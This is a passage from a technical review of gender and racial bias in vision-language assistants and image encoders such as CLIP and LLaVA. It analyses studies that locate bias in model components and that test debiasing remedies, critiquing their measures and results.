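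The paper counts a rise in the last column as less bias, but by its own definition, a rise means that LLaVA agreed more often that a male nurse was female. Weakening the first vision layer brought the probability of agreement to about 0.51, which is what one would expect if LLaVA could no longer tell who was in the picture. The researchers warn that they may have damaged LLaVA's ability to interpret images without reducing its bias, but they suppose that a damaged model would default to "no", which would have lowered the number.

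The last row casts doubt on the other five. The change was +0.161 whether the researchers scaled the weights to 50%, 70% or 90%, and they suspect that the intervention never reached the output. That is plausible, because LLaVA-1.5 takes its image vectors from the second-to-last layer, but then the change should have been zero. If the original 0.326 was measured under different conditions, all six changes may be too high by about 0.16. In that case, the vision layers had almost no effect, and weakening the first and middle language layers made LLaVA more accurate about gender, which is nearly the opposite of what the table seems to show.

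### Removing single attention heads

A similar search failed in two text-only models. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, audited a published method that is meant to find the attention heads responsible for unfair answers and switch them off. The test uses questions about groups, such as whether men or women are more trustworthy, and counts any choice between them as unfair. Alam repeated the method on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and switching off the selected heads made the answers no fairer for any of the sets tested.

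One set of heads appeared to lower Llama's rate of unfair answers by 12.7 points, but 31% of the output had become impossible to classify, so the bias score alone would have made a broken model look fairer. Qwen's rate started at 76%, and random sets of heads from the same layers moved it to anywhere from 64% to 100%, so comparing a chosen set with a single random one proves nothing. The prompt mattered far more than the heads. On a related set of questions, removing an instruction to play a persona cut Qwen's rate from 97% to 18%.

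Alam found no concentration of biased heads in the final layers of Qwen or Llama, and in most versions of the analysis the selected heads came earlier than chance would predict. These results also weaken the common view that bias is concentrated in the final layers. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier studies of text-only models mostly found the biased heads and neurons there, such as in the last four layers of GPT-2. The high figures for LLaVA's late language layers seem to agree with those studies.

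The search has gone better in CLIP's image encoder. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* looked for attention heads whose output resembled words for a gender more than words for an occupation, and found four among 384. The study switched a head off by replacing its output with its average over all pictures, so that the head no longer responded to the individual picture.

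| CLIP's answers for photographs of doctors | Original | Four heads switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Women classified as doctors | 13.4% | 29.6% |
| Women classified as nurses | 78.2% | 55.3% |
| Men classified as doctors | 37.2% | 38.3% |
| Men classified as nurses | 39.4% | 36.7% |

One head in the last layer accounted for most of this change. Across all 42 occupations, a measure of how strongly the predictions depended on gender fell from 0.381 to 0.362, and accuracy rose from 64.3% to 64.7%. For ten random sets of four heads from the same layers, the measure stayed at 0.381 on average. This control makes the result much more convincing than those for LLaVA, although the researchers tuned their selection thresholds on the same photographs they used for the evaluation.

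The overall improvement is small, and some of the errors shifted from doctors to nurses. CLIP became 7.6 points more accurate on doctors but 5.4 points less accurate on nurses, because it mislabeled more nurses as doctors. The same procedure failed for age, where switching off three heads changed the measure only from 0.224 to 0.222. Gender stereotypes about jobs may pass through a few heads in CLIP while age stereotypes are spread more widely, or the method may be worse at finding heads that respond to age.

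### Making the language model look at the picture

Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ViD*, attribute the bias to language priors, where an assistant answers from what is usual in text and neglects the picture. Its lead author also led the activation-replacement study. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Unimodal Biases in Multimodal Large Language Models*, give an example that involves no social group. A model is shown a photograph of a World Cup venue and asked which country hosts the next World Cup after that one. It may answer "Qatar" from the words "next World Cup" and ignore the venue. An assistant that calls a female guard a man may be making the same kind of mistake.

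ViD is short for "vision-dominant", but the remedy doesn't touch the image encoder. It changes attention inside the language model, most strongly in the last third of its layers:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) · V

Here QKᵀ/√d scores how relevant each token is to each other token, V contains the information they pass on, and d is the length of the vectors in Q and K. The added matrix M can block a connection by setting its score to −∞. Zhao and colleagues compared five patterns of blocked connections on 5,000 photographs and chose the one that lets words draw on the picture but not the reverse. When words could draw only on other words, LLaVA named a gender in 4.9% of its answers, and 63% of those said "male". This is the most direct evidence in the study for a male default in the language model, but it is based on only 244 answers.

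Their bias score is the share of answers with the correct gender among answers that mention a gender. The last column below shows correct answers as a share of all answers.

| Assistant and photographs | Correct, when a gender is named | Answers that name a gender | Correct, out of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, COCO | 67.1% → 99.8% | 100% → 91.2% | 67.1% → 91.0% |
| LLaVA, FACET | 92.7% → 99.3% | 100% → 95.4% | 92.7% → 94.7% |
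| LLaVA, FairFace | 96.6% → 98.0% | 100% → 95.4% | 96.6% → 93.4% |
| InstructBLIP, FACET | 89.0% → 98.1% | 100% → 100% | 89.0% → 98.1% |
| Shikra, FACET | 91.8% → 89.0% | 5% → 44.2% | 4.6% → 39.3% |

The improvements for LLaVA on COCO and for InstructBLIP are large and don't come from leaving out the person's gender. On FairFace, LLaVA named the correct gender less often than before, and its score improved because it left out the gender when it might have been wrong. Whether that is a loss depends on the use, since a neutral answer is often fine. In a separate test on FACET, the share of wrong answers fell only from 11.4% to 9.7%, a relative drop that the paper reports as its headline figure of 14.7%.

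ViD needs no training and adds less than 1% to response time. In a test of whether an object is present, it hardly changed LLaVA's accuracy (82.6% before and 83.1% after), but the share of present objects that LLaVA recognised fell from 82.3% to 75.8%, apparently because the model had become less likely to answer "yes".

These results show that LLaVA's picture vectors contain enough information to get most people's gender right, and that the language model wasn't making full use of it. They don't show much about stereotypes, because the score counts calling a female guard a man and calling a female nurse a man as the same mistake, though only the first fits a stereotype.

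### How much disagreement is left

Some of the studies disagree because their measures give good scores to opposite behaviour. A model that can't tell men from women is ideal on the GLIP measure, because it will report the same nonexistent objects around both, but it would do very badly on the ViD measure. When Zhao and colleagues applied the GLIP study's face-averaging remedy to LLaVA, the share of genders it identified correctly on FACET fell from 92.7% to 73.7%. They list this as a failure to reduce bias, but a remedy that blurs gender should have this effect.

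The models also differ in design. GLIP receives a list of nouns, and CLIP's text encoder produces a vector for comparison, so neither has a language model that could add its own assumptions to an answer. PaliGemma2 and LLaVA each have one, so the text side probably matters more in them, and the results for CLIP and PaliGemma2 don't contradict each other.

The question of which part carries the bias may not have a single answer. Suppose System A's 25-point gap arises because its encoder registers gender and its language model links women with nursing. Hiding gender in the encoder would close the whole gap, and so would removing the link from the language model. Each part would seem to account for 100% of the bias, so two teams that each tested a different part could reach opposite conclusions from correct data. The GLIP results may reflect this kind of overlap, because changing the image and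 text sides together reduced the bias by less than the sum of the separate reductions.

In this example, most people would attribute the bias to the language model, since the encoder has to register gender for the chatbot to describe people correctly. The encoder is biased only if its vectors also place the woman closer to "nurse". None of these chatbot experiments distinguishes between the two cases.

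The attention head that leads CLIP to label female doctors as nurses shows that CLIP has a stereotype of its own, but it is uncertain whether that stereotype reaches a chatbot. The head is in the encoder's last layer, which LLaVA-1.5 doesn't use, and the researchers measured its effect only on the single vector that CLIP compares with text, not on the vectors that a chatbot receives. A test that weakens only the encoder's link between women and nursing could show whether the stereotype affects the chatbot's answers, provided the chatbot can still tell women from men afterwards.

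## Gender and race in the answers of vision-language assistants

Developers can measure bias in what a finished assistant says about people in pictures, even if they can't tell which part of the assistant carries it. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)*, did this for 22 open models with 1 billion to 34 billion weights. They found that most of the models answered differently for men and women when asked about things a photograph can't show.

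### Traits, skills and jobs

The researchers used 5,000 photographs of adults, half of them women, from four existing collections. They tried to exclude pictures with clues to the person's job, such as a hard hat. They asked a larger model, InternVL2-40B, whether each picture showed a recognisable job, and dropped every picture for which it gave "yes" a probability above 25%. This removed about half of the pictures in one collection.

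The questions covered 20 character traits, 21 skills that often appear in résumés, and 40 occupations. A typical question was "Can this person work independently?", with the options "yes", "no" and "unsure". The researchers varied the wording and the order of the options, since either can change a model's answer. For each question, they computed

gap = mean p(yes | photographs of men) − mean p(yes | photographs of women)

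and counted the question as biased if a t-test found the two means significantly different (p < 0.001). A model's bias score is the share of traits, skills or occupations that count as biased. The table shows the largest gaps, averaged over all the models.

| Questions | Linked most with women | Linked most with men |
|---|---|---|
| Traits | friendly, creative, enthusiastic, generous, passionate | irritable, stubborn, arrogant, moody, humble |
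| Skills | communicate effectively, maintain consistency, multitask, plan effectively, follow protocols | work under pressure, lead |
| Occupations | hairdresser, nurse, designer, secretary, receptionist | construction worker, labourer, carpenter, mechanic, chief |

Eight of the ten traits most strongly linked with men were negative; the exceptions were "humble" and "wise". To check whether this merely reflects which adjectives writers use for each gender, Girrbach and colleagues repeated the test with adjectives that are much more common in text about one gender. "Sullen", "weird", "notorious" and "awful" are more common in text about women, but the models linked them most strongly with men.

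Facial expressions may explain part of this. The photographs are not matched pairs, and if the women in them smile more often, a model that associates smiles with friendliness and straight faces with moodiness would produce much the same pattern. Removing pictures with job clues doesn't help here. The results for occupations are harder to explain this way.

Those results largely follow the American labour market, where women make up 92% of secretaries and 3% of carpenters. In the InternVL2 and Bunny families, the rank correlation between a model's bias and women's share of each occupation was above 0.7. The clearest exception was "cleaner", which the models linked with men. The official figure used for comparison, 88% women, covers maids and housekeeping cleaners. Women are only 39% of janitors and building cleaners, so the models may have connected the word with that job instead.

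The models were asked whether a job would suit the person. Real imbalances in who does a job could help a model guess what job a stranger has, but the fact that most nurses are women is no reason to think that a particular woman would make a better nurse than a particular man.

The newer and more capable models tended to have the most occupational bias. Three InternVL2 models were biased on more than 80% of occupations, while most of the LLaVA-1.5 models were below 40%. The score counts significant gaps but ignores their size, so this ranking deserves some caution. For InternVL2-26B, one of the three, "unsure" was the most probable answer to 57% of all prompts. A model can answer "unsure" every time and still count as biased if the small probability it assigns to "yes" differs between men and women. When Girrbach and colleagues counted only the answers the models would have given, nine of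 the ten most biased occupations stayed the same, which supports the list of occupations more than the ranking of models.

The study also includes nearly the reverse of the ten-encoder experiment, with four LLaVA-1.6 assistants that started from the same CLIP encoder but had different language models. The two built on Vicuna were among the less biased on occupations, while the one built on Mistral was biased on 72% of occupations and the one built on Hermes on 80%. Girrbach and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to the language model, but other assistants in the study fit that explanation less well. BakLLaVA, which also contains a Mistral model, was biased on fewer than 40% of occupations, and MobileVLM-7B, which contains Vicuna, was biased on 55%. The later training probably matters as well.

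### The same question with and without a picture

A more direct way to find out what pictures contribute is to compare the answers a model gives when a person is described in words with those it gives when the person is shown in a picture. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-4o and invented students in *Edu-MMBias*. They used the image generator DALL-E 3 to draw students who differed in race, gender, social class, health and hobbies, and two experts checked the pictures.

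One test measured how readily GPT-4o associated a group with pleasant or unpleasant words, weighted by the model's stated confidence. In another, the model chose which of two equally qualified students should get, for example, a recommendation. Both tests give an index from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral. The table shows the distance from 0.5.

| Attribute | Association, text | Association, pictures | Choice, text | Choice, pictures |
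|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.012 | 0.215 | 0.009 | 0.187 |
| Social class | 0.045 | 0.172 | 0.063 | 0.154 |
| Health | 0.038 | 0.141 | 0.045 | 0.128 |
| Gender | 0.021 | 0.068 | 0.018 | 0.060 |
| Hobbies | 0.015 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.035 |

The picture results for race, class and health were significant, but none of the text results was. A distance of 0.187 is large. If GPT-4o never refused to answer, that distance would mean it chose students from the favoured side about 69% of the time. Gender bias wasn't significant in either format, so these results don't extend to the gender gaps in the 22 open assistants.

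The distance from 0.5 doesn't show which group benefits, and that group isn't always the one a reader would expect. Most of the ten models in the wider study favoured students from poorer backgrounds when they had to choose. Li and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 had no significant associations in the first test, but that even models with neutral associations could be biased when choosing between students.

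Raj, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *VIGNETTE*, made a similar comparison with Llama 3.2 11B. They generated pictures of two people side by side doing the same thing, such as cooking, and asked the model which one to hire for a related job. The model chose British, Scottish, European and Hispanic people more often when it had the picture than when it had only text, and chose Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Pakistani people less often.

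Raj and colleagues conclude that vision biases the model against Asians. The comparison shows a change in that direction, but not that anyone ended up at a disadvantage. If, for example, the model chose Thai candidates 60% of the time from text and 50% from pictures, the pictures would have removed a bias. This is plausible because, across the three models in the study, people labelled "Asian" were chosen more often than those labelled "Caucasian" even with pictures.

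The most extensive comparison comes from Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*. They took questions from BBQ, a widely used text-only test of bias, and replaced the descriptions of people with generated pictures. In one example, a man and a woman arrive late for a board meeting. The model is asked which of them was the secretary, and the only justified answer is that there is no way to know. All 23 open models gave this answer less often with pictures than with text, by 29 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 10 points for Qwen2.5-VL 72B to 53 points for InternVL3.5-38B. When a model did choose someone, it chose the stereotyped answer about three-quarters of the time.

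BBQ has been public for years, so some of the models may have trained on its questions, which would inflate their text scores. The picture version also leaves out the written story, which makes it less obvious that the necessary information is missing. Both could exaggerate the effect of pictures, though probably not enough to explain a loss of 53 points.

### Why the encoder may not be the source

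Raj and colleagues present their comparison as a way to separate the image encoder's influence from the language model's, and they attribute the change to the encoder. But adding a picture both introduces the encoder's associations and gives the language model an unfamiliar kind of input, to which its safety training may not apply.

As with System A, an encoder that merely registers a student's race can trigger a stereotype that the language model learned from text. The language model has also learned not to express such stereotypes when a written question mentions race. If it learned this mostly from written examples, it may still express them when race appears only in a picture. The bias would then appear only with pictures, even though it came entirely from the language model.

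Safety training seems to cover text better than images. In *MMAligner* (2026), four open assistants refused unsafe requests an average of 32 percentage points less often when part of the request was in a picture. This could affect the GPT-4o results, because Li and colleagues count a refusal to choose between students as neutral. A model that refused every written question would get a perfect score on text, whatever associations it had.

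Errors in perception are a less likely explanation. Rezaei and colleagues found that their models could identify the relevant attributes in the pictures with 90% to 95% accuracy but still failed to answer "unknown". One would expect this from gaps in safety training, but an encoder that identifies people correctly can still encode stereotypes about them.

A picture can change a model's answers even if it shows nobody. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) compares gender bias in stories about people's relationships when models are given a full picture, a blank picture or no picture. Bias appeared in all three conditions. On one measure, every model favoured men when given the blank picture, including GPT-4o and three others that favoured women in the other two conditions. An encoder can't find a man or a woman in a blank picture, so this reversal must come from how the model handles the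 presence of a picture. Similarly, *CSR-Bench* (2026) reports that irrelevant pictures made most models more likely to pass judgement on people, perhaps because the models treat a picture as additional evidence.

Comparisons between separate models are even harder to interpret. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), the text-only Qwen2.5-7B had a bias score of 21.4 when it wrote stories for users who stated their gender. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which received a picture instead, scored 27.3. The picture may have triggered more stereotypes than the words did, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B had also been trained further on pictures and text, which could have added some.

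A better test would include written cues in the image, such as the sentence "The student on the left is Black" on a plain background, so that the information passes through the encoder without a face. If the bias were as strong as with photographs, gaps in safety training would be the better explanation, but if it disappeared, the most likely cause would be the way the encoder represents faces.

### Debiasing the whole assistant

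Girrbach and colleagues tried several remedies on five of their assistants. The cheapest was to add an instruction to the prompt, such as a reminder not to judge people by their gender. The others change the model, and all of them use the loss

L = |p(yes) − 0.5| + |p(no) − 0.5|

Fine-tuning adjusts the language model's weights to reduce this loss. LoRA, a lighter form of fine-tuning, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices that developers can add or remove. Prompt tuning trains 20 extra vectors that go in front of every prompt. Pruning removes the parts of the language model that matter most for L and least for MME. The table shows the share of biased questions after each remedy and the relative change on two tests of general ability.

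| Remedy | Traits | Skills | Occupations | MMBench | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 48% | 56% | – | – |
| Instruction in the prompt | 80% | 40% | 41% | −11% | −3% |
| Prompt tuning | 14% | 2% | 15% | −59% | −57% |
| Pruning 10% | 54% | 40% | 33% | −35% | −17% |
| Pruning 50% | 42% | 28% | 31% | −92% | −51% |
| Fine-tuning, full | 38% | 18% | 29% | −24% | −17% |
| Fine-tuning, LoRA | 56% | 22% | 38% | −10% | −14% |

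Prompt tuning removed the most bias, but it left the assistants useless for most purposes. Pruning is a poor choice too, and the MME column makes it look better than it is because the researchers used MME to decide what to prune. LoRA looks like the best starting point. It removed much more bias than the instruction did and lowered MMBench scores by about the same amount, though it lowered MME scores more.

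The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. Fine-tuning almost eliminated the bias of InternVL2-8B on skills and occupations, but it made LLaVA-1.5-13B, which had been the least biased of the five, more biased. Developers should therefore measure a model's bias before they try to remove it, as Barikeri and colleagues concluded from their work on DialoGPT.

The loss is also an odd measure of success, because it rewards a model for giving "yes" and "no" equal odds on whether a stranger can multitask, when the right answer is "unsure". After training, the probabilities of all three options moved closer together. The assistant treats men and women more alike because its answers are closer to random, which may also explain some of the drop in its score on MMBench, another multiple-choice test. The researchers held back half of the traits, skills and occupations for testing, so the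 effect extends beyond the training questions. But they didn't test whether it extends to descriptions or stories, where debiasing a text-only Llama had failed.

Instructions did better in *BiasFreeBench*, where they generally beat training. The studies' different measures help reconcile the two results. *BiasFreeBench* scores the reply, so an instruction succeeds if it makes a neutral answer the most likely one. Girrbach and colleagues compare probabilities, and an instruction can leave a gap between them that users never see. The table probably understates the value of a good instruction for a developer who cares only about what users read.

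### Editing activations

Another option is to edit a model's activations while it runs. Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *DSO*, a study from Apple, have in mind a blind user who asks an assistant which person in the room is the doctor. Their method changes an activation vector h to

h′ = h + λ · (a ⊙ h + b)

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors number by number. Training finds a and b, and the user or developer can then set λ anywhere from 0 (no change) to 1 (full strength). The other remedies that alter the model have no such dial, although developers can switch LoRA off.

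Training uses reinforcement learning. For each occupation, the researchers check whether the model's answers mostly follow or contradict the stereotype. Answers of the more common kind get a reward of −1 and the others get +1, which pushes the model towards an even split. A penalty keeps most of a and b at zero, and a limit on how much the output probabilities can change protects the model's other abilities.

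The bias measure is

bias = average over occupations of |P(stereotyped answer) − P(counter-stereotyped answer)|

The absolute value matters because a signed average could be zero for a model that picks only men, which follows the stereotype for doctors but contradicts it for nurses. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that earlier editing methods often lowered the signed average while increasing the bias for individual occupations. They report that their method gave the best trade-off between bias and ability among the editing methods they compared, with changes equivalent to less than 0.005% of the model's weights.

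An even split is a sensible goal if both people are wearing scrubs and nothing identifies the doctor. If one of them has a badge, the assistant should read it. A developer who increases λ would need to check that the assistant still reads the badge.

### Fairness without harm

A remedy can also equalise two groups by making the model worse for both. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, rule this out by requiring that

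error of the debiased model on group a ≤ error of the ordinary model on group a

for every group a. Girrbach and colleagues report ability only for all pictures together, so their results can't show whether any remedy meets this condition. The drops on MMBench make it doubtful.

Tan and colleagues tested 13 methods on image classifiers, using seven datasets and more than 10,000 hours of computing on A100 chips. Most methods did no better than an ordinary classifier with carefully chosen training settings. The most reliable was RandAugment, which applies random changes to the training pictures and wasn't designed to reduce bias. It improved accuracy on all seven datasets and improved results for the worse-served group on six of them.

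Tan and colleagues recommend RandAugment as a way to improve fairness without harm. It did little harm, but the gap between the groups widened slightly on five of the seven datasets because the better-served group gained more. Whether this counts as progress depends on whether one cares more about the worst-served group or about equality. RandAugment also offers no obvious protection against stereotypes, since randomly rotating a picture of a nurse does not change who is shown as a nurse.

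They measured the accuracy of 12 assistants on questions such as whether a person has wavy hair, but didn't debias any of them. Size was again a poor guide to fairness. From the smallest to the largest model, the average gap between groups grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points in LLaVA-1.6 and shrank from 10.5 to 3.2 points in Gemma 3. Switching to another model family usually changed the gap more than moving to a larger model did, so a developer may gain more from comparing existing assistants than from debiasing the first one chosen.

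### When gender is visible

All the remedies so far push a model to treat men and women alike. They therefore face the same objection as Multi-Modal BlenderBot, that an assistant should state a person's gender when it is visible and useful to the user.

Lin and colleagues respond with difference-aware fairness, an idea from research on text-only models. Its proponents argue that a fair model should recognise when groups really differ, for instance when a law exempts one gender from a duty, and that common debiasing prompts make models worse at this.

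Their method, BioPro, follows this idea by removing gender directions from a picture's vectors only where the gender seems unclear. With the main gender directions as the columns of a matrix U and the picture's vectors in H, the projection is

H′ = (I − UUᵀ) · H

where I is the identity matrix. Lin and colleagues apply it only below a threshold δ along the first direction, and they choose the δ that maximises

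share of unclear pictures below δ + λ · share of clear pictures above δ

using pictures that people have already sorted into the two kinds. A larger λ protects more of the clear pictures.

They tested BioPro on photographs from COCO. The table shows how many captions contained a gendered word.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5, gender unclear | LLaVA-1.5, gender clear | LLaVA-NeXT, gender unclear | LLaVA-NeXT, gender clear |
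|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 36.2% | 80.3% | 15.9% | 72.6% |
| Stronger of two prompts | 16.3% | 54.9% | 7.1% | 38.7% |
| Projection for every picture | 20.3% | 61.9% | 11.3% | 55.5% |
| BioPro | 23.0% | 68.7% | 12.3% | 64.1% |

A good method lowers the values in the first and third columns and leaves the other two unchanged. The prompt instructed the models not to assign a gender when it was unclear, but they also became much less likely to mention a visible gender. BioPro balances these two aims better, and caption quality hardly changed.

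BioPro still removes many legitimate gendered words. COCO has about three times as many pictures with a clear gender as with an unclear one. With that mix, for every unclear picture in which BioPro removes the gendered words from LLaVA-1.5's caption, it also removes them in nearly three clear ones. For LLaVA-NeXT, the figure is more than seven. This may be acceptable if wrongly calling someone a man is much worse than calling a woman "a person", but a user who relies on the descriptions might disagree. The table also counts any gendered word, right or wrong, so a caption that calls a woman "a man" would count as keeping her gender.

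BioPro also tests only whether gender is visible, not whether it is relevant. Most of the photographs that Girrbach and colleagues used show the person's gender clearly. BioPro is designed to leave such pictures alone, so an assistant that treats men as better leaders would probably keep doing so.
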